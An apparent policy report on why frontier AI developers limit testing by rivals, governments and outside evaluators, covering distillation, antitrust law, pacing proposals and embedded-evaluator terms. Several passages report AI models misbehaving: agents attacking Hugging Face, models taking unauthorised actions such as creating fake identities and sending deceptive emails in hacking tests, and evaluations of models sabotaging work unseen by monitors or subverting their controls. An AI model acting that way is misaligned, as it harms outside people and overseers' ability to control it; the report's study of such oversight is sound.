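There is much less evidence that fear of revealing test methods has stopped any cross-testing. At the time of the pilot, Anthropic was publicly releasing several of its evaluations, including the blackmail scenarios and a set of tasks that measure whether a model can sabotage work without a monitor noticing. A company that publishes its tests has little reason to object to a rival seeing them. It may be more protective of the techniques that draw out a model's best performance, which Bucknall and colleagues warn can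 also improve products. The pilot made little use of these techniques because it focused on how models behave rather than the limits of their ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on fears of distillation, though not in a dispute over joint testing. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025, people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026), OpenAI then compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, and used the results to adjust its models. OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety.

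That answer points to a problem for any agreement, because the same questions that check a rival's safeguards can also show a company what its own model needs to beat. Anthropic promised to keep some access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not explain how it would tell those uses from the ones it had just banned. The quarrel did not end the pilot, and the two companies published their results together a few weeks later. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes the timing as intriguing.

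Distillation is also a doubtful reason to refuse a test of this kind because the pilot produced so little material. Anthropic's scores for help with harmful requests came from about 1,000 conversations in which the tested model replied 16 times each, and another 250 in which it would have replied about 40 times each, for a total of roughly 26,000 replies. Any paying customer could collect that many, and a rival that intended to cheat would be better off using an anonymous account than a test the other company was watching. The risk grows if testers can read the model's raw reasoning or see the probabilities behind its answers. That may help explain why the draft stopped at API access, but no one involved has said so.

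Developers also risk bad publicity, because a competitor has a reason to choose embarrassing tests and advertise the results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponize anthrax, and OpenAI reported that Claude often declined to answer simple factual questions. The companies exchanged results before publishing them to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, but they could not control the press coverage. Engadget discussed the findings alongside the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, over a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

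A warning from a rival might also become evidence in court. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, has called for developers to test each other's models. He said that if one of them released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". That liability is a large part of the scheme's appeal, because it would make warnings hard to ignore. Ehsan sees it as a reason for a company's lawyers to refuse, because the first developer to join would have a written record of known risks that developers outside the scheme would lack. But a warning from METR or a government tester would create much the same record, so liability better explains why developers are reluctant to be tested at all than why they are reluctant to be tested by a competitor.

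Release schedules matter most for pre-release testing, which the pilot and the draft both left out. A rival can help stop a dangerous release only if it sees the model beforehand. The developer would have to show its main competitor what it was about to sell, reveal roughly when, and wait for the results. OpenAI replaced its leading models within weeks of the pilot, so even a short wait could be expensive.

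CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview* reports that in July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that competitors get time to assess major new models before release. The government would step in if a company failed to address serious concerns. By September, the proposal included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that Musk said the other developers had not accepted it.

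That comes close to a documented refusal, although only Musk has described it, and he did not give the others' reasons. A wish to avoid delay is a plausible motive, because release dates have commercial value. Another is the risk under competition law, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised in connection with cooperation between developers.

### Why developers share reports of attacks

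The same companies have been more willing to share information about outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. According to press reports in April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about suspected distillation of their models. American officials later accused several Chinese developers of this practice.

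This exchange is narrower than the information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members had signed by 2025. That agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as a way of getting past a model's safeguards), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access), and capabilities that could endanger the public. Distillation reports fit most naturally under threats.

A distillation report mostly describes what somebody else did. It might list the accounts that sent suspicious queries and the pattern that identified them, so the recipient can block the same accounts. The developer that sends it admits to having been a target and may reveal something about how it detects abuse, but it doesn't tell competitors how its model performs or where its safeguards fail. A test report on a developer's own model is much more useful to a competitor, which could quote it to customers.

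If a third company copies Claude cheaply, the copy competes with ChatGPT as well, so OpenAI gains little from Anthropic's loss. But if Anthropic finds a fault in ChatGPT, some of OpenAI's customers may switch to Claude. Developers therefore have a common interest in preventing copying, but their interests partly conflict when they test each other's models, even though fixing the faults they find would make everyone safer.

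Sharing reports of attacks also takes little extra work, since the developer has usually collected the information already to protect its own business, and it does not delay a release. Companies can start with small exchanges and stop if the others give nothing back, which suits the reciprocity that Oye describes. Developers still have some temptation to free-ride, since one that has blocked an attacker may not mind much if the attacker moves on to a competitor.

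The pattern extends beyond security to lobbying. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (Palazzolo and Efrati) describes an "unholy alliance" between companies whose leaders can't stand each other, formed for self-preservation as the Trump administration prepared its rules for AI. Lobbying exposes few technical secrets, so the alliance is more evidence of shared interests than of trust.

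The Forum's agreement also covers information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, which fits this explanation less well because it can concern the sender's own model. If members share that information as readily as they report attackers, a common outside threat matters less than it seems to. The agreement allows companies to share but does not show how often they do. Counts of the reports in each category would be a fairly direct test.

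### Handing the test to someone else

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown more enthusiasm for testing by outside evaluators than by competitors. Together with Google, they are planning an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the body would support third-party testing before release, write incident-reporting rules and accredit auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of September, they had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

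An outside evaluator does not compete with the developer, but the developer still needs staff to support the tests and time for them before release. The developer also loses the expertise of people who build such models, which is why Musk thinks competitors are better placed than governments to spot technical risks. Some people worry that the founders of an industry body could write standards that keep competitors out, especially developers of open-source models. Ehsan has the same concern about two dominant companies certifying each other.

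The leading developers seem to care more about who tests their models than about how much the tester can see. The draft agreement would have limited OpenAI and Anthropic to testing models that each could already buy from the other. But in early 2026, at about the time their lawyers were working on the agreement, both companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

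## Does competition law prevent developers from cooperating on safety?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. Developers were already worried about it in 2024, when Anthropic asked the US government to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this uncertainty can deter cooperation that a court would probably approve. The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. American law gives rivals considerable room to test each other's models, but very little to agree to slow down.

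### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any commercial contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement between companies, though an unwritten understanding is enough. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model therefore doesn't break Section 1, even if its rivals then separately decide to do the same.

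Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning that they presume the agreements harm competition and do not consider justifications. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining an agreement's purpose and effects and weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. A court may also apply the rule of reason to an output restriction if it has little experience with that kind of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, must agree on rules before they can sell a match.

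Courts applying the rule of reason count only benefits to competition. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that cut-price engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. An unnamed antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may prevent courts from accepting less competition in return for more safety. If so, developers that test each other's models still face little legal risk, because the tests don't reduce competition. An agreement to delay products would reduce it, and courts might not accept safety as a justification.

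A supportive federal official cannot guarantee that a developer won't be sued, because many parties can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, and the Justice Department can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who bring most antitrust cases and can normally collect three times their losses.

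### Four kinds of cooperation

| What the developers agree to do | How a court would probably judge it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a vulnerability | By its effects, with little harm to find | Including prices, customer lists or product plans |
| Test each other's models | By its effects | Testing unreleased models, which can reveal launch dates |
| Use a common test threshold | By its effects | Shutting out smaller rivals, or promising to stop work if a model fails |
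| Delay a release | Possibly as illegal in itself | Having no outside body that applies an objective test |

Suppose a developer finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards and suspects that it also works on other companies' models. If the developer warns them, each company still decides for itself how to fix the problem and what to sell. The Justice Department and the FTC considered a similar case in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. They said companies could usually exchange technical information about threats without raising antitrust concerns, provided they left out matters such as prices and strategic plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures from antitrust law.

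A legal analysis published by Mondaq argues that warnings about model vulnerabilities, malicious users and incidents can resemble this kind of exchange. The 2015 Act is an imperfect fit, though, because it concerns threats to computer systems. A report that criminals are using a model to break into networks would fit its terms much more easily than a report that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The Act was also originally set to expire in September 2025, so its protection depends on Congress renewing it.

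Testing a rival's model should also be fairly safe under competition law. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing if anyone challenged it. Publishing the results may even help competition by making it easier for customers to compare products. The legal risk rises if the tests cover unreleased models, because companies that know each other's launch plans can compete less fiercely without agreeing to. The draft agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by excluding unreleased models.

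Developers who agree on a common test threshold are setting a standard. They might agree on one test of how much a model helps with biological weapons and on the score that counts as dangerous. American law already directs courts to judge recognised standards bodies by the effects of their work, and the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might qualify. One danger is that only large companies could afford the test. Another of the Chamber's experts warns that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition.

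The legal risk also depends on what happens when a model fails the test. An analysis of pacing agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight describes a possible checkpoint system, in which a model that reached a certain level of ability, such as breaking into software unaided, would have to pass further safety checks before its developer continued. The threshold is only a shared measurement if each company decides for itself what to do after a failure, but it starts to look like an agreement to restrict output if they all promise to stop.

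Felstead examines that kind of promise using a scheme for "coordinated pausing" proposed by Alaga and Schuett in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have found adequate safeguards. The scheme has four versions:

- Each developer decides on its own whether to pause. The legal risk is small because there is no agreement.
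- The developers sign a contract to pause. A court could well treat this as illegal in itself.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. One company's failure would still hold back another's product, but the auditor's independence gives the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

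All four versions could produce exactly the same pause. The legal risk comes from competitors making the decision together, however good the decision is.

### The missing guidelines

Until recently, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse an agreement. They also set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume an agreement lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it.

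The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped frontier developers, presumably because they are so few and so large. The bigger loss for developers was probably the published method of analysis. Under the guidelines, for example, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a restriction that was reasonably necessary for a useful joint project, even if they would otherwise have treated it as illegal in itself.

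The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in 2026. In September, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, indicated that the department was also considering guidance specifically on AI safety. Several of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

The legal question became much more prominent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had sped up progress since the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

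Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

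Only the second step requires rival companies to coordinate directly. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, how developers structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but did not ask it to join the discussions.

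It is unclear how narrow that would be. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Even if those discussions were short, they would concern the very thing the companies compete on. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, which goes further than Amodei's wording.

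Not all developers thought they needed legal protection to begin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company could start work on giving the public more confidence without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

### The class action

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

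The plaintiffs say the agreement mostly took shape in public on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

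The plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down for safety reasons. They do not object to a company doing so on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court used similar reasoning against the engineers.

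The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Agreeing with an opinion is different from promising to act on it, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat companies' parallel behaviour as a conspiracy. Private commitments between the companies would strengthen the plaintiffs' case, but almost all the evidence described in press reports is public.

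No ruling appears to have been reported by early December, so the suit shows only that developers face a real risk of being sued. It provides little evidence about joint testing, because the allegations Huamani describes concern the slowdown, not the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025.

### How officials answered

Officials were mostly unsympathetic to the request for a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep out challengers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition.

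Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, also opposed special treatment for AI. She argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Two of the replies were more encouraging for joint testing. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products, but he added that legitimate collaboration on safety and security is already legal. Woodward also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and he offered to meet with any developer that had a concern. He pointed to the 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model.

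The companies' best reply is that private parties could still sue them. Neither Kanter's opinion nor a meeting with Woodward would have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Even a developer that expects to win has to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents, and it faces triple damages if it loses. Agency guidance would help somewhat, because courts can treat it as persuasive. But it does not bind them, and only Congress can create a new exemption.

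The officials' best point is that if safety tests and warnings are already legal, an exemption would mainly protect agreements on output and release dates, where customers have the most to lose. It could also help the companies that are already ahead. Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI, although the Chamber doesn't say how many it asked.

### The routes that already exist

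Before working together, developers can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter. The department replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intentions and doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. Woodward's offer of a meeting makes that somewhat less likely, and several of the Chamber's experts thought a letter would suit AI safety well.

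The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection. It requires courts to use the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures, which can include joint research, testing and the exchange of technical findings. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, rather than three times those losses. The Act also lets companies recover legal fees in some cases they win.

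Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that jointly design safety tests or exchange technical benchmarks. Its main protection applies only to companies making or carrying out a contract, so the binding agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 may have been more likely to qualify than a looser arrangement. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict how the companies market or supply their products, so it probably would not protect a joint delay.

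Felstead proposes to fill that gap by amending the Act to let developers agree to pause in response to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. He also wants the agencies to issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, and he supports an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. The Law Reform Institute had drafted such a bill by May 2025. Guidelines would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw them, as happened in 2024.

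The information-sharing exemption seems easier to justify than the one for pauses because it would protect exchanges that leave companies free to compete. The pause amendment would require courts to accept less competition for the sake of safety, and someone would have to decide when a safety trigger was genuine. Felstead mentions another possible route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president consult industry about voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. That would resemble the government-backed coordination Amodei wanted, but the president would have to be willing to use it.

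A law that imposed the limits directly would make the waiver largely unnecessary, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. Amodei (2026) moved toward such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which outlines legislation that would include testing requirements and limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

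A 2023 European Commission regulation also exempts certain research and development agreements between companies from EU competition rules, on the reasoning that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. This exemption may help developers that build a safety test together. It is less clear whether it would cover one company testing another's finished product, or an agreement to delay a product.

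### How much of the refusal the law explains

The timing suggests that antitrust law is not the main reason developers do so little joint testing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. Three months later, Frontier Model Forum members announced their information-sharing agreement, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic began testing each other's models. They did both without a waiver. On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the class action, six AI companies signed a White House accord on safety practices that included audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The class action did not stop these companies from making common safety commitments, though the government's role may have reassured their lawyers.

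The law may do more to explain why joint tests are so limited. OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their agreement, and neither has said why. A cautious lawyer would have advised this, but so would an engineer worried about trade secrets. Musk's proposal for regular calls and pre-release testing carries more legal risk than the pilot did. If the competitors also jointly decided whether to delay a release, their lawyers would have good grounds to object. The companies could reduce the risk by reporting their findings to the government and letting each company or a regulator decide what to do.

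Antitrust law is a much better explanation for the lack of an agreement to slow down. Any developer may legally slow down alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026. But a company that slows down for long may lose customers to competitors that do not. The obvious remedy for this prisoner's dilemma is a binding agreement among the competitors, which is the kind of agreement Section 1 of the Sherman Act is most likely to forbid.

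## Why do developers limit what governments and outside evaluators may see?

Competition law gives developers little reason to keep a model from a government or a nonprofit evaluator, because neither sells a rival product, but developers have limited their access anyway. Arguments over what developers had agreed to allow date back to the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

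### What developers promised at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced at the summit that leading developers and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes a more specific promise by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release.

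The published text is much vaguer. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session on testing, makes developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. It says governments should make sure outside evaluations take place before and after release. But it sets no deadline or level of access, and it doesn't say that any company will give a model to the British institute. It also gives each government responsibility for models "developed within their countries", which, read literally, leaves OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to the United States.

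By the spring of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI access to a model before release, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which cited Politico. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given it access.

Whether the other three broke a promise depends on what they told British officials in private. Sunak's wording suggests a firmer commitment than the chair's statement contains, but no text of such a commitment is public. OpenAI and Anthropic later let the institute test unreleased models, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so their conduct in early 2024 looks more like delay than refusal.

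### Testing by the American government

OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with the American institute, now called CAISI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It adds that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers have repeatedly given CAISI deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025.

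Developers can withdraw from US government testing at any time, no law requires them to submit a model, and CAISI cannot delay or block a release, as The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* explains. The article argues that companies take part because they expect the alternative to be legislation. If so, their cooperation does not show that they are comfortable with what the government might do with the results.

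### The fear that disclosure will be used against the discloser

A developer that shows officials a dangerous capability gives them a reason to restrict the model and possibly evidence for enforcing existing laws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Trump's AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. NIST's announcement of the testing agreements mentions no limit on how other agencies may use what CAISI finds.

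In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The White House then asked the company not to give more customers access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives two apparent reasons. Officials worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The first reason fits developers' fear that revealing a dangerous capability will lead to restrictions, but Anthropic had already announced this capability publicly, so keeping test results from CAISI would not have helped it avoid the request.

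In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

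Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report, says that the government acted after officials discovered a jailbreak, but not how they discovered it. They may have found it through CAISI's tests, another agency's use of the models, or a tip from outside the government. There is therefore no public evidence that Anthropic lost its two best products because it had shared test results.

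Even if CAISI did find the jailbreak, refusing the tests might not have protected Anthropic, because the models were already on the market and anyone with access could have looked for the same weakness. An earlier test might have found it before the launch, when it would have been much easier to fix. The episode suggests that the government can remove a product abruptly, but it is weaker evidence that sharing results makes removal more likely. A company's lawyers could still conclude that officials will have fewer reasons to act if they know less about a model's weaknesses.

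Fear of hostile treatment does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from working with CAISI. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic then had as much reason as any developer to expect hostile treatment, yet it renegotiated its agreement with CAISI two months later. It may have judged that withdrawing would bring worse treatment.

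Officials can also use a disclosure against the developer in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack, though it could hardly have kept it secret for long because Hugging Face was the victim. A developer can more easily withhold a failure that harmed nobody outside the company, and outsiders are least likely to learn about those near misses in any other way.

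### A testing framework that the government will not publish

The administration has been secretive about its own side of the arrangement. On 4 August 2026, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on the finished framework and told them it would not be published. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieces together its contents from accounts by people familiar with the meeting and from other press reports.

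The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither criterion was clearly defined. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. A developer can therefore hand over a model without knowing which results would worry the government.

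Taking part may also disrupt a developer's research. The government would hold submitted models in high-security environments, where the developer's own employees would have limited access during the review. These controls would help address the risk from models that haven't been released, such as one of those behind the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that uses its newest model for research could lose much of that use for a month.

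The Next Web reports that officials had considered a mandatory 90-day review but changed it to a voluntary 30-day one before the administration decided not to publish the terms. The secrecy could reduce participation further. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes an industry worry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

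In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The administration was still refusing in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It may have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, because they could show an adversary which capabilities the United States fears most. That is a weaker argument for withholding the definitions, the length of the review or the rules on how agencies may use the results.

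### How Britain lost access in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic may have resented UK AISI's findings. That summer the institute had reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic might also have doubted that the institute could contain a stronger model, because it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards.

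Neither motive fits the rest of the evidence very well. OpenAI's model was in the same report, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so the restriction did not single out the institute.

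Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for this, but Minval Politika notes that nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with Washington to widen access at home and abroad. The suspicion became more plausible later that month, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies".

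If Politico's report is accurate, the refusal in late September came more from Washington than from the developers. A company that had lost two products to export controls in June and was about to sell shares to the public had obvious reasons to comply. An American request is the best available explanation in the case of Mythos 5.1, but this is still an inference.

Anthropic remained open to some outside testing. On 9 September, while the dispute over Mythos 5.1 was in the news, it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

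### Two versions of employee-like access

By mid-November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published terms for the employee-like access they had promised in September, and the terms differ considerably.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. It will try to share details when a question really requires them. The six are also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

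OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate question.

| Evaluator and company | Question and duration | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
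| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine the controls on them; four months | Agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second study not yet settled | Records and model versions from that run | Independent findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are; six weeks | Selected models, documents and researchers | Public findings, but none about internal-only models |
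| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Described only as "deep access" | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff embedded at OpenAI will examine whether models try to subvert the controls around them or their own alignment, meaning their tendency to do what their developer intends. The staff will receive code, training data and the results of training runs, and will be able to query earlier versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

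OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem to Apollo in confidence.

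Even after an approved conversation with an employee, Apollo may publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI's terms give evaluators deep access but limit them to a narrow set of questions, which someone has to choose in advance. Evaluators with training data, source code and unreleased versions of a model can investigate questions that no customer could. However, the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's brief at Anthropic, by contrast, covers that company's practices.

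OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face, called Altman's pledge of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". Korbak has a grievance, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers.

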